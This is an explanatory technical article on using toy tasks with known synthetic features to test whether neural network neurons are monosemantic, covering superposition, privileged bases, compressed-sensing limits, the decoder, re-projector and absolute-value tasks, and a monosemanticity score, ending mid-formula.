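# Toy tasks with known features as tests of neuron interpretability

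## Why measuring a neuron's meaning needs a known answer

A toy task with known features is a small artificial problem on which researchers train a small neural network to find out what its individual neurons respond to. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained network does in terms of its internal parts. The researchers invent the meaningful properties of the input, called features, so they have a complete list of them. Nobody has such a list for a language model, which makes it hard to say what a neuron means, or even how many things it means.

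### Neurons and features

A neuron is one unit in a layer of a network. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a nonlinearity, a function whose graph is not a straight line. The usual choice in this work is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones.

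A feature is one independent property of the input, though the word has no settled definition. In a photograph it might be a curve or a dog's snout, and in a text it might be the language or the mention of a particular person. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) is the starting point for most of this research. In it, the researchers considered three working definitions without committing to any. Features tend to be sparse, meaning that any given one is absent from nearly every input. Elhage and colleagues guessed that people with a modest public presence are mentioned in far fewer than one in a million tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads).

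Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, call a neuron monosemantic if it corresponds to one natural feature of the input and polysemantic if it fires for several unrelated ones. Monosemantic neurons make a network easier to interpret because a researcher can label each one and use the labels to work out how the network operates. Large language models seem to have few of them. Even in a small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron that responded to Korean text, academic citations, HTTP requests and English dialogue.

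### Superposition, and how it differs from polysemanticity

The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition. The outputs of a layer can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per neuron. If the layer represents features linearly, each feature has a direction in this space, and an input with several active features is represented by the sum of their directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature. A space of *d* dimensions can contain at most *d* directions at right angles to one another, so a layer that represents more than *d* features must have some directions that overlap. An active feature then adds a false signal, called interference, to the reading of any feature whose direction overlaps its own.

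Features can share a dimension with little error if they are rarely active. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, in which two features share a single dimension. Let each feature *f*₁ and *f*₂ independently be 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise, and store only the difference, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. To read the features back, take ReLU(*h*) for the first and ReLU(−*h*) for the second. This fails only when both features are active, because *h* is then 0, the same as when neither is. That happens with probability ε², or once in ten thousand inputs if ε is 1/100. The decoder recovers a share of each feature's variance equal to 1 − ε/(1 − ε), which is about 99% for the same ε and approaches 100% as the features become rarer. A decoder without a nonlinearity recovers at most half, however rare the features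 are.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of features as being in superposition when it meets two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap that of at least one other feature in the set (their inner product is not zero), and a single decoder must recover every feature's value to within a chosen tolerance. This definition does not involve neurons, which people who use "polysemantic" and "in superposition" as synonyms tend to miss.

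Shi and colleagues show the difference with two features in a two-neuron layer. Suppose that the first neuron carries *f*₁ and the second carries *f*₂. Both are monosemantic. Now rotate the feature directions by 45 degrees, so that the neurons carry

(*f*₁ − *f*₂)/√2 and (*f*₁ + *f*₂)/√2.

Each neuron now responds to both features, so every neuron in the layer is polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because the layer has two dimensions for its two features. The feature directions are still at right angles, so neither feature interferes with the other, and rotating back returns the original values exactly.

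If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, and each feature affects at least one neuron, then some neuron must respond to more than one feature. This crowding therefore produces polysemantic neurons. But a polysemantic neuron is only weak evidence of crowding, because the features may simply lie at an angle to the axes the researcher is examining.

### When a single neuron is worth asking about

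In a layer without a nonlinearity, there is no reason to expect features to line up with neurons. For example, a language model represents each word by a list of numbers called an embedding. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix *M*, and multiply the weights that read it by the inverse, *M*⁻¹, the two changes cancel and the network computes exactly what it did before, although each coordinate now holds a different mixture. Nothing singles out the original coordinates, so whatever any one of them means is arbitrary.

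A nonlinearity changes this because it acts on each coordinate separately. If each neuron in the two-neuron layer has a ReLU, the unrotated version is unaffected as long as the features are never negative. In the rotated version, an input with *f*₂ = 1 and *f*₁ = 0 gives −0.71 and 0.71, which the ReLUs turn into 0 and 0.71. An input with both features at one half also gives 0 and 0.71. The layer's output is now the same for both inputs, so the choice of axes matters. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis, and use the word "neuron" only for axes of this kind. They add that a privileged basis does not guarantee that features will align with it. But asking whether features align with neurons only makes sense if the layer has a privileged basis.

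Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested whether the nonlinearity causes representations to align with the neuron axes. He trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, with activation functions built to act along other directions. He also avoided other ingredients that might favour particular axes, such as normalisation and certain optimisers. After training, the activations clustered around the directions built into the activation function and did not align with the ordinary neuron axes. Untrained networks did not show this clustering. This is good causal evidence, though it comes from small networks and image data.

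The rule that only a nonlinearity confers this status needs a qualification. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined the channel that carries information between the layers of a language model. By the argument above, the channel's coordinates should be arbitrary, but they were not. The suspected cause was Adam, a popular training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. A follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, found that the effect disappeared when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam. The architecture argument therefore still describes what the network can compute, but the training procedure can favour some axes even when the architecture does not.

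### No list, no count

Suppose a layer has proper neurons. To call one of them polysemantic, a researcher has to count the features it responds to, which requires a list of possible features.

Whether a neuron counts as monosemantic can depend on which candidate features a researcher lists. For example, a layer can multiply two numbers *x* and *y* using the identity *xy* = ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²)/4, with some neurons helping to approximate the square of the sum and others the square of the difference. A researcher who varies *x* and *y* one at a time will find that every neuron responds to both, and will conclude that the neurons are all polysemantic. Another researcher whose list contains *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* will conclude that they are all monosemantic, even though the two researchers agree about every activation in the network.

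A language model comes with no list of its features that could settle such a dispute, and studying examples is a poor substitute. Elhage and colleagues point out that many language-model neurons look interpretable when one examines only the inputs that activate them most, but also respond more weakly to other things. Better methods have not removed the problem. Sparse autoencoders, which search a network's activations for feature directions, have become a standard tool since 2023, but *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) still needed a synthetic model, with 16,384 feature directions fixed in advance, to check whether the usual quality scores track real quality.

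### The reasoning behind toy tasks

The toy approach starts from the list and builds the network afterwards. Its logic runs as follows:

1. The experimenter generates the features, so their identities and their values on every input are known.
2. The task rewards recovering those features, so the network has a reason to encode them.
3. The experimenter can therefore check each neuron against the list, for instance by activating one feature at a time and recording which neurons respond.

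The argument is weak where it assumes that a network will encode the features that are useful for its task. We expect training to produce this result, but no theorem guarantees it. Jermyn and colleagues chose tasks in which the features are naturally useful, and they rightly claim only that this gives "a reason to believe that the model will encode these features".

This expectation can fail when features occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to reproduce six features that came in three pairs, with the two members of a pair always active together. When the features were rare, the network represented all six separately. As the features became more common, each pair collapsed into a single direction that carried roughly the sum of its two members, even though the task still required six separate values. If a neuron had carried one of those sums, a check against the list of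 six would have marked it as polysemantic, even though the network was representing the pair as a single feature. Drawing the features independently, as Jermyn and colleagues did, prevents this failure but does not rule out others.

Some evidence points the other way. Brill and Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, built a synthetic dataset with a more natural structure, in which a hierarchy of hidden variables determines the value that the network must predict. A linear readout could recover those variables from the trained network's activations, which is encouraging because the network could have fitted the targets some other way. But a network does not necessarily use a value that an outside decoder can extract, as Shi and colleagues stress, and no single neuron need represent that value. It is therefore reasonable to expect a network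 to represent a task's known features, but this has to be checked for each new task.

### From compression to neurons

Elhage and colleagues published the first of these experiments in September 2022. Their basic network compresses *N* features into a smaller number of dimensions with a matrix *W*, then estimates the original values as ReLU(*W*ᵀ*W***f** + *b*), where **f** is the vector of feature values and *b* the biases. When features were common, the network represented only as many as it had dimensions. When they were rare, it represented additional features using overlapping directions, which showed that superposition does arise in a trained network. However, the network's middle layer has no nonlinearity, so it has no neurons in the strict sense.

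Elhage and colleagues therefore put a ReLU on the middle layer as well, which gave them neurons to inspect. Many of these neurons represented a single feature when features were common, and sharing increased as features became rarer. But the design had a flaw, which they acknowledged. Copying features from input to output doesn't require a nonlinearity in the middle, so the ReLU only made the task harder. When that layer had adjustable biases, training made them all positive, which kept every neuron in the range where a ReLU is linear. (Positive biases would also make the rotated two-neuron layer above work.) They then moved on to a task that does need the nonlinearity, computing the absolute value of each feature.

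One limitation remained because the middle layer both crowded the features together and contained the neurons under study. Its width therefore set both the amount of crowding and the number of neurons. A researcher testing whether neurons share features because there are too few neurons could not add neurons without also reducing the crowding.

In November 2022, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger separated the compression of features from the number of neurons. In their design, a fixed random matrix compresses *N* features into *d* numbers. The network takes those *d* numbers as input, passes them through a hidden layer of *k* neurons, and is trained to output one of three targets: the original features, a second random mixture of them, or their absolute values. Because *k* can be set independently, the experimenter can supply one or two neurons per feature without changing how compressed the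 input is, and see whether each feature gets its own neuron.

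## How the synthetic inputs are made

Each training example starts as a list of 512 numbers, one per feature. Jermyn and colleagues set each number independently. With probability 1 − ε the feature is absent and its value is 0. Otherwise it is active, and its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In most of their experiments ε is 1/64, so on average *N*ε = 512/64 = 8 features are active. The number of active features varies between examples, with a standard deviation of about 2.8, and roughly one example in 3,000 has none.

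This distribution comes from Elhage and colleagues, who called the uniform range arbitrary and thought an exponential or power-law distribution would also have been natural. They gave each feature an importance, which scaled the penalty for getting it wrong. Jermyn and colleagues dropped the importances. They also generated fresh examples for every training batch, so memorising old ones would not help a network.

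### What the features imitate

Jermyn and colleagues wanted their inputs to share three properties with the text that language models learn from. Text has more features than a model has input dimensions, each feature appears very rarely, and some features are far more common than others. The default generator reproduces only the first two, because it gives every feature the same ε. Its features are also active much more often than many features in text. If each feature were active only once in a million inputs, the generator would need 8 million features to keep 8 active on average.

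A variant of the generator gives the features unequal frequencies, with the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature proportional to *i*^(−1.1). This imitates Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The most common feature is then about 13 times as frequent as the tenth and more than 950 times as frequent as the last. Jermyn and colleagues list ε = 1/64 for these runs too. If that were the average frequency and the power law held exactly, the most common feature would have to be active with a probability of about 1.5, so either the average is lower or the most common features depart from the power law.

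In both versions the features are independent of one another, whereas related properties of a text tend to occur together.

### From 512 features to 64 numbers

The fixed random matrix that compresses the features, *P*, has 64 rows and 512 columns. The network's input is the product

**x** = *P* **f**,

where **f** is the list of feature values. Each column of *P* is the direction of one feature in a 64-dimensional space. If only features 17 and 203 are active, with strengths 0.8 and 0.3, the input is 0.8**p**₁₇ + 0.3**p**₂₀₃, where **p**₁₇ and **p**₂₀₃ are the corresponding columns.

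In the basic experiment of Elhage and colleagues, the network learned the compressing matrix, so training could arrange the feature directions to suit the decoder. Training often put two features in exactly opposite directions, because a ReLU turns negative interference into zero. A random projection prevents this, because about half of the overlaps between random directions are positive and training can change only how the network processes the input.

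### How large the interference is

Jermyn and colleagues don't report the size of the interference, but a short calculation gives it. Suppose that every column of *P* has length 1. (The scale makes no difference to the comparison, because multiplying *P* by a constant changes the signal and the interference by the same factor.) The simplest way to read feature *i* is to take the inner product of the input with that feature's direction:

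**p**ᵢ · **x** = *f*ᵢ + Σ *f*ⱼ (**p**ᵢ · **p**ⱼ), summing over all *j* ≠ *i*.

The first term is the true value and the sum is the interference. Two random directions in 64 dimensions have an average inner product of 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√64 = 0.125. The contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so we add their variances. The mean square of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is 1/3. With 8 active features, the variance of the reading of an absent feature is therefore

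8 × 1/3 × 1/64 = 1/24,

which is a standard deviation of about 0.20.

The interference is typically smaller than the average strength of an active feature, which is 0.5, but each of the 504 absent features also produces a reading. Suppose a decoder reports every feature whose reading exceeds 0.5. If we treat the interference as normally distributed, the decoder will report about four of the eight active features, along with three or four absent ones.

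The readings are even worse as estimates of the feature values, with an average squared error of about 0.042 per feature. A decoder that always output 0 would have an error of ε/3, or about 0.005, which is about one-eighth as large.

A better choice of *P* would reduce the overlap between directions only slightly. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of *N*(*N* − *d*)/*d* on the total squared overlap of *N* unit-length directions in *d* dimensions, counting each pair twice. For 512 directions in 64 dimensions, the bound is 3,584 and the expected total for random directions is 4,088, so even the best possible arrangement would remove only about 12% of the total.

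A better linear decoder could avoid doing worse than the constant answer, for instance by shrinking its readings, but it would still be limited by having only 64 numbers to work from. Shi and colleagues show that when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, as in the default generator, any linear decoder leaves at least (*N* − *d*)/*N* of their total variance unexplained. Here that is 448/512, or seven eighths, so a network must rely on its nonlinearity to do well on these inputs.

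### How many numbers are enough

Compressed sensing is the mathematics of recovering a mostly-zero vector from fewer measurements than it has entries. Jermyn and colleagues take from it the condition that exact recovery is possible only if

*d* = Ω(*N*ε log(1/ε)).

The symbol Ω means that *d* must be at least some constant multiple of the expression in brackets. The logarithm is there because the active features have to be identified. There are about 10¹⁷ ways to choose 8 features out of 512, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 39. The expression in brackets roughly approximates this logarithm, giving 8 × ln 64 ≈ 33. The network has 64 input numbers, so the default setting satisfies the condition if the unknown constant is 1.

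Jermyn and colleagues predict where recovery should start to fail by treating the logarithm as order one and dropping it. The boundary then falls where the number of active features equals the number of dimensions, *N*ε = *d*. With 512 features and 64 dimensions, that means 64 active features, or ε = 1/8.

Dropping the logarithm makes a substantial difference, since its value is 4.2 at the default setting and still 2.1 at ε = 1/8. If we keep it and leave the constant at 1, the boundary moves to ε ≈ 1/26, or about 20 active features, less than a third of the original prediction. This is closer to the experiments, where monosemantic neurons began to decline at about 16 active features. But I wouldn't put much weight on the agreement, because the formula describes how the requirement grows and can't locate the boundary in a network of this size. The answer depends on the constant. With a constant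 of 2, the default setting would need 67 dimensions and would already be slightly past the boundary.

The theorem behind the formula also concerns a slightly different problem. In *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery*, Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues (2011) proved that the logarithm is unavoidable for stable recovery, in which the decoder must also give a good approximation when the vector is only approximately sparse. The toy inputs are exactly sparse and contain no noise, so a decoder could in principle try every small set of features until it found one that reproduced the 64 numbers exactly. With a random *P*, perfect arithmetic and fewer than 64 active features, the smallest set that worked would almost certainly be the right one. So *N*ε = *d* is a sensible boundary for exhaustive search. But with 8 active features, a decoder would have those 10¹⁷ sets to try, so this boundary doesn't show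 what a small network can do in one pass.

### Why the kind of decoder matters

More practical decoders need more dimensions, and how many depends on the method. Write *s* for the number of features active at once.

Sparse optimisation is the classical method. One version, basis pursuit, picks the feature list with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed input. Shi and colleagues report that, for suitable matrices, including some random ones, this recovers every combination of *s* active features exactly with a width *d* of order *s* log(*N*/*s*). Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the required width.

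A single linear map needs a much wider layer. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) studied linear maps that read every feature to within a fixed error, whichever *s* features are active. They proved that a width of order *s*² log *N* is enough and that one of order (*s*²/log *s*) log(*N*/*s*) is necessary. The required width grows nearly quadratically with the number of active features, but only logarithmically with the total number of features, *N*.

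The square comes from the worst case, in which all *s* active features interfere with a reading in the same direction. Their overlaps then add up, so each must be smaller than the permitted error divided by *s*. Typical overlaps between random directions shrink only as 1/√*d*, so making them *s* times smaller takes *s*² times as many dimensions. The harder part of the proof shows that choosing the readout directions separately from the feature directions does not remove this *s*² factor.

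However, worst cases may be rare. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) considers a given set of active features and random directions. The interference then has mixed signs and grows only as √*s*, so a width of order *s* log *N* is enough for a linear map to succeed with high probability.

These linear guarantees are of little use at the size of the toy task. For 8 active features and a permitted error of 0.5, Garg and colleagues' construction needs more than 6,000 dimensions, although 512 would be enough to give every feature its own. Their lower bound for linear maps does not apply either, because for these values of *N* and *s* it requires a permitted error above 2.2, and no feature exceeds 1. Vompa's bound requires about 590 dimensions to keep every reading within 0.5 on nine inputs out of ten. These theorems describe how the number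 of dimensions needed grows in large layers, so the limit of one eighth of the variance is more informative here.

A ReLU network with one hidden layer is a third kind of decoder. For features that are either on or off, Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and a ReLU to each linear reading does not appreciably reduce the required width, because a ReLU never reverses the order of two readings. If no threshold on the reading separates the inputs that contain a feature from those that don't, applying a ReLU won't separate them. But this result covers only one ReLU per output, whereas each output in the network of Jermyn and colleagues is a weighted sum of many hidden neurons. Garg and colleagues leave two-layer decoders of this kind to future work.

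The guarantee for sparse optimisation does not carry over to a network with one hidden layer either. Sparse optimisation algorithms typically estimate the active features, calculate which part of the input the estimate does not account for, and use that remainder to correct the estimate, repeating these steps as needed. The network must approximate the result in a single pass.

The guarantees for sparse optimisation and for a single linear map cover every combination of *s* active features, whereas training minimises the average squared error over the inputs that the generator produces. The earlier example of two features in one dimension can't handle both being active, so it doesn't cover every combination, but its average error is very low when the features are rare.

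## The three tasks and the network that learns them

Jermyn and colleagues used the same kind of small network for every task. It multiplies its 64 inputs by a matrix *L*₁, adds a bias to each result, applies a nonlinearity, and multiplies the results by a second matrix *L*₂:

**h** = ReLU(*L*₁**x** + **b**)

**y** = *L*₂**h**

Here **h** lists the activations of the *k* hidden neurons, and **y** is the output. Most runs used a ReLU, but some used a GeLU, a smoother function that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs.

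We can also write the output as a sum over neurons:

**y** = Σ **v**ⱼ ReLU(**u**ⱼ · **x** + *b*ⱼ),

where **u**ⱼ holds the input weights of neuron *j* and **v**ⱼ holds its output weights. A neuron with a negative bias stays at zero until **u**ⱼ · **x** exceeds the size of that bias. Above this threshold it adds a multiple of the fixed pattern **v**ⱼ to the output.

The output layer has no bias and no nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the outputs of their networks, which removed any interference that made an output negative. Here a negative output counts as an error, and only the hidden neurons can filter out interference.

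Most decoder runs used 1,024 neurons, two per feature, and the absolute-value runs used 2,048. A decoder with 1,024 neurons has about 590,000 weights and biases, nearly all of them in *L*₂. Each training step at that width used 8,192 fresh examples.

### Inputs, targets and losses

| Task | Input | Target | Number of outputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature decoder | *P***f** | **f** | 512 | ‖**f** − **y**‖² |
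| Re-projector | *P***f** | *Q***f** | 64 | ‖*Q***f** − **y**‖² |
| Absolute value | *P*(**f**₁ − **f**₂) | abs(**f**₁ − **f**₂) | 512 | ‖abs(**f**₁ − **f**₂) − **y**‖² |

The double bars denote the length of a vector, so each loss is the sum of squared errors over all outputs. *Q* is a second random matrix of the same shape as *P*, and both stay fixed throughout training. In the absolute-value task, **f**₁ and **f**₂ are two separately drawn lists of 512 features each, and abs removes the sign of each entry of their difference.

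In the earlier example, only features 17 and 203 are active, with strengths 0.8 and 0.3. The decoder and the re-projector both receive 0.8**p**₁₇ + 0.3**p**₂₀₃. The decoder should output 0.8 in position 17, 0.3 in position 203 and 0 in the other 510 positions. The re-projector should output 0.8**q**₁₇ + 0.3**q**₂₀₃, where **q**₁₇ and **q**₂₀₃ are columns of *Q*. In the absolute-value task, if feature 17 is active in **f**₁ and feature 203 in **f**₂, the input is 0.8**p**₁₇ − 0.3**p**₂₀₃, but the target is the same as the decoder's.

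Subtracting one list from another gives each feature a sign and nearly doubles the number of active features, because an entry of **f**₁ − **f**₂ is zero only if the feature is absent from both lists or has exactly the same value in both. At the default setting of ε = 1/64, about 16 entries are nonzero on average, compared with 8 in the other two tasks. The network in the absolute-value task therefore has to handle a denser input as well as remove the signs. In the decoder experiments, monosemantic neurons began to decline at about this density.

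### A nonlinearity with nothing to do

These tasks make the hidden ReLU useful, which it was not in the network that Elhage and colleagues trained to copy its input. That network computed **h** = ReLU(*W***f**) and then ReLU(*W*ᵀ**h** + **b**), with the same matrix *W* in both steps.

One version had ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons. Networks this small were hard to optimise, so the researchers trained 1,000 for each setting and examined the one with the lowest loss. When each feature was active at least half the time, every neuron represented a single feature. At somewhat lower frequencies, the three most important features kept their own neurons, while the next three shared the remaining two. Once features were active no more than 4% of the time, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form enough pairs for all ten features.

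These results are tidy, but in larger versions of the network, positive biases kept the hidden neurons linear. Removing the biases didn't solve the problem, because with enough features the network could simulate a bias by averaging over many of them.

Training favoured this solution because the ReLU on the outputs already filtered the interference. With linear hidden neurons, the network could store features in any directions, and the hidden ReLU only ruled out some of those arrangements. Elhage and colleagues described this as a significant weakness of the model, since it would use the hidden nonlinearity only when the task required it.

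### Absolute values

The absolute value, the target they chose instead, has a simple exact form in ReLU neurons:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

Elhage and colleagues drew each active feature uniformly between −1 and 1 and trained the network to output its absolute value. They let the input and output weights differ, whereas the copying network had used one matrix for both. With three features and six neurons, the network learned the expected solution, which uses two neurons for each feature, one for positive values and one for negative values.

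They then gave the network 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features at two neurons each. There was no random projection, so every neuron had direct access to every feature. The neurons changed as the features became rarer:

| Probability that a feature is active | Neurons after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | all monosemantic |
| 0.3 | still monosemantic |
| 0.1 | a few slightly polysemantic |
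| 0.03 | a small number highly polysemantic, representing features of low importance |
| 0.01 | more polysemantic neurons, alongside many monosemantic ones |
| 0.003 | polysemantic neurons respond to still more features |
| 0.001 | all highly polysemantic |

Elhage and colleagues judged how polysemantic each neuron was by looking at plots of the weights. In the intermediate range, many neurons fell between the two types, with a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for one or more secondary features. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from the primary feature, so a researcher who looked only at those would mistake the neuron for a monosemantic one.

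The importances probably explain part of this pattern. Each feature's weight in the loss was 0.8 times that of the one before it, so the first 20 features carried nearly 99% of the total importance. A network could give those 20 their own neurons and ignore the other 80 with very little increase in loss. When sharing first appeared, it therefore mostly involved features that hardly affected the loss. The experiment is good evidence that neurons can share a computation, but weaker evidence about what happens when all features matter equally.

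Elhage and colleagues also worked out how some of the shared neurons operate. One kind had input weights of roughly 2 for one feature and −½ for another, with output weights of ½ and 2. If the first feature is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which contributes the correct value of 1 to the first output but a false 4 to the second. If the second feature is −1, the activation is ½, which contributes the correct 1 to the second output and a false ¼ to the first. Nearly all the interference falls on the second output. Another neuron pushes that output well below zero whenever the first feature would cause the false signal, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

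That arrangement depends on the ReLU at the output, which the network of Jermyn and colleagues lacks. The arrangement also deals with interference caused by sharing neurons. In Jermyn and colleagues' network, the random projection mixes the features before they reach any neuron, so there is interference to remove even when neurons are plentiful.

### How far a linear network could get

The share of the target's variance that a network explains is a better guide than its raw loss to how much each task depends on the nonlinearity. A score of 0% means the network does no better than a constant guess, and 100% means it predicts perfectly. As Elhage and colleagues point out, changing how rare the features are changes the task, so raw losses at different settings measure different things. Jermyn and colleagues don't report the variance a purely linear network would explain, but their set-up is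 simple enough to calculate it.

The network can always implement a linear solution. Sixty-four neurons with large positive biases can each pass on one of the 64 inputs plus a constant, and one more neuron that is always on can cancel the constants. *L*₂ can then apply any linear map to the result. This takes only 65 of the 1,024 neurons, so if a linear solution were good enough, training could settle on it and leave nearly all the neurons unused.

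**The decoder.** As Shi and colleagues showed, a linear decoder leaves at least seven eighths of the variance unexplained, because the 64 inputs fix **f** in only 64 of the 512 directions in which it varies. The best linear network therefore explains

*d*/*N* = 64/512 = 12.5%

of the variance. Any random *P* with 64 independent rows reaches this limit if the readout weights are optimal. *The Persian Rug*, a study of networks that learn their own compressing matrix, uses the same kind of sparse inputs and reaches a consistent result. When all the features have the same distribution, *The Persian Rug* (2024) reports, the loss of a linear model falls in proportion to the number of dimensions added.

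On the default inputs, a constant guess has a loss of about 2.64, and the best linear decoder has a loss of about 2.31. When a single feature is active, the linear decoder returns on average only one eighth of that feature's strength in the correct position, and it spreads small false values over the other positions. This fraction differs between features because some directions overlap more than others by chance. If the entries of *P* are normally distributed, the fraction has a standard deviation of about 0.02 across features.

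These figures apply when every feature is equally common. In the variant with power-law frequencies, a linear decoder can concentrate on the common features, so it explains more than 12.5%.

**The re-projector.** The best linear network for this task computes the best linear estimate of **f** and multiplies it by *Q*. Because *Q* is unrelated to *P*, its rows point no more towards the 64 known directions than towards the unknown ones. The network again explains 12.5% of the variance on average, and the figure for any particular pair of matrices should typically be within half a percentage point of that. The two matrices must be independent because, if *Q* equaled *P*, the network could explain all the variance by copying its input to its output, and the nonlinearity would again be unnecessary.

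**Absolute value.** A linear network explains none of the variance here. Write *s* for a signed feature, and suppose that a linear reading predicts its size as *a* + *cs*. The values *s* and −*s* are equally likely and have the same size. Averaging the squared error over the two gives

(|*s*| − *a*)² + *c*²*s*².

The second term is never negative, so the best choice is *c* = 0, which makes the guess constant. The same argument covers any linear combination of the 64 inputs, because reversing the sign of every feature reverses the sign of every input and leaves the target unchanged. A linear network therefore can't use its information about the signed features to predict their sizes, however good that information is.

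A nonlinear method such as exhaustive search could in principle explain almost everything in each task, so the nonlinearity accounts for up to 87.5% of the variance in the decoder and re-projector tasks and all of it in the absolute-value task. All three tasks are a large improvement on the copying network, where training favored linear neurons.

The calculation only rules out good solutions in which every neuron is linear, so the neurons don't have to be monosemantic. A network could still use nonlinear neurons that each respond to dozens of features, and combine them in *L*₂. The experiments were meant to test whether training produces such neurons.

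### What the decoder leaves open

The decoder is the most direct of the tasks because each of its outputs corresponds to one feature. A neuron devoted to feature 17, for example, can feed into the output for that feature.

One objection to such a direct task is that the targets contain the complete list of features, so the training signal separates feature 17 from feature 203. If the trained neurons match the list, they may do so only because the experimenter supplied it as labels. A language model receives no such labels. It learns to predict text, and any features it represents have to be useful for that.

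The re-projector task avoids this objection. Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, suggested it to Jermyn and colleagues. Each of the 64 outputs is a random mixture of all 512 features, so the target doesn't single out any one feature. The input is a different random mixture of the same features. In this respect the task is closer to that of a layer inside a language model, which reads one compressed vector and writes another.

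Individual features can still matter in this task because only a few are active at once. If every feature were always active, with normally distributed values of equal variance, the best prediction of *Q***f** would be linear, and rotating the feature vector would not change the distribution of the data. A neuron would then have no reason to respond to one feature rather than a mixture. With sparse features, a nonlinear network can do better by working out which few are active. So if a neuron in the re-projector responds to a single feature, that specialisation must come from the statistics of the inputs, because the targets don't identify individual features.

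The re-projector and the decoder are still closely related. Under squared error, the best prediction of *Q***f** is *Q* times the best prediction of **f**. We can therefore turn any trained decoder into a re-projector by replacing its output matrix *L*₂ with *QL*₂, without changing the hidden neurons. If the decoder has monosemantic neurons, the re-projector can use the same ones.

But the re-projector's loss gives it more freedom. *Q* compresses 512 numbers into 64, so errors in 448 of the 512 directions have no effect on the output. The network can fail to distinguish some combinations of features without increasing the loss, as long as the 64 mixtures come out right. Monosemantic neurons are still one good solution, but the loss favors them less than the decoder's does, so finding them in the re-projector would be stronger evidence than finding them in the decoder.

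### What absolute values add

The decoder and the re-projector only convert features from one format to another. In the absolute-value task, the network outputs a new function of each feature, which is closer to what we usually mean by computation.

It also changes how many neurons a feature needs. In the plain construction, each feature has two neurons, one for each sign. A single neuron computing ReLU(*s*) gives the correct answer for positive values and 0 for negative ones. If the features are rare and the neuron can read *s* without interference, it explains about half the variance of |*s*|. With 512 features, the two-neuron construction takes 1,024 neurons, so it uses every neuron in a layer that would give the decoder two per feature.

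Elhage and colleagues suggested treating the positive and negative values of a feature as separate features. In the compressed task, this makes the comparison with the decoder quite exact. Each signed feature becomes two half-features, at most one of which is active at a time. Their directions in the input are **p**ᵢ and −**p**ᵢ, and each is active with a probability of about 1/64. The absolute value is the sum of the two half-features, and *L*₂ can add them without a nonlinearity.

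The task is therefore equivalent to decoding 1,024 features from the same 64 numbers and then adding them in pairs. Jermyn and colleagues used 2,048 neurons, which is two per half-feature, just as the decoder has two per feature. Much of the extra difficulty thus comes from crowding, and I would be cautious about attributing any difference in the results to computation itself. The pairs of opposite directions, though, make the layout more regular than 1,024 random directions would be.

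Researchers have kept using the task because its correct mechanism is known. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used it to examine transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate one layer of a model using neurons that are rarely active. The original layer computed absolute values exactly, with two ReLU neurons per feature. With a suitable penalty on activity, the transcoders learned those same neurons by default.

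Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with the first three features equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The transcoder developed an extra neuron that responded to this input and produced all three outputs. Nothing in the original layer corresponds to this neuron, because that layer handles each feature separately. The extra neuron appeared because it let the transcoder process a common input with fewer active neurons. The effect requires both the repeated input and the penalty on activity. Olah presents the work as preliminary.

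Even so, the example shows that a neuron can come to represent something that is not on the experimenter's list of features, although every input is still a combination of the listed features and the correct computation has not changed. Jermyn and colleagues' generator avoids this particular problem because it draws new strengths for every example and almost never produces the same nonempty input twice.

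The compressed-computation task in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) is closely related. It requires a network to compute more ReLU functions than it has neurons. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network on the same task with a different loss.

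## Scoring how many features a neuron responds to

After training, the experimenter can show the network one feature at a time. For each of the 512 features, Jermyn and colleagues build a single-feature probe, an input in which that feature has strength 1 and all the others are absent. The random projection turns the probe for feature *j* into the column **p**ⱼ. A ReLU neuron with input weights **u** and bias *b* therefore responds with

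*h*ⱼ = ReLU(*w*ⱼ + *b*), where *w*ⱼ = **u** · **p**ⱼ.

The number *w*ⱼ is the neuron's effective weight on feature *j*. Full strength is a sensible setting for the probes because a neuron with a negative bias that is silent when a feature has strength 1 is also silent when that feature appears alone at any lower strength.

### The formula and its terms

The monosemanticity score divides the neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses:

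*r* = max(*h*ⱼ) / (δ + Σ max(0, *h*ⱼ)),

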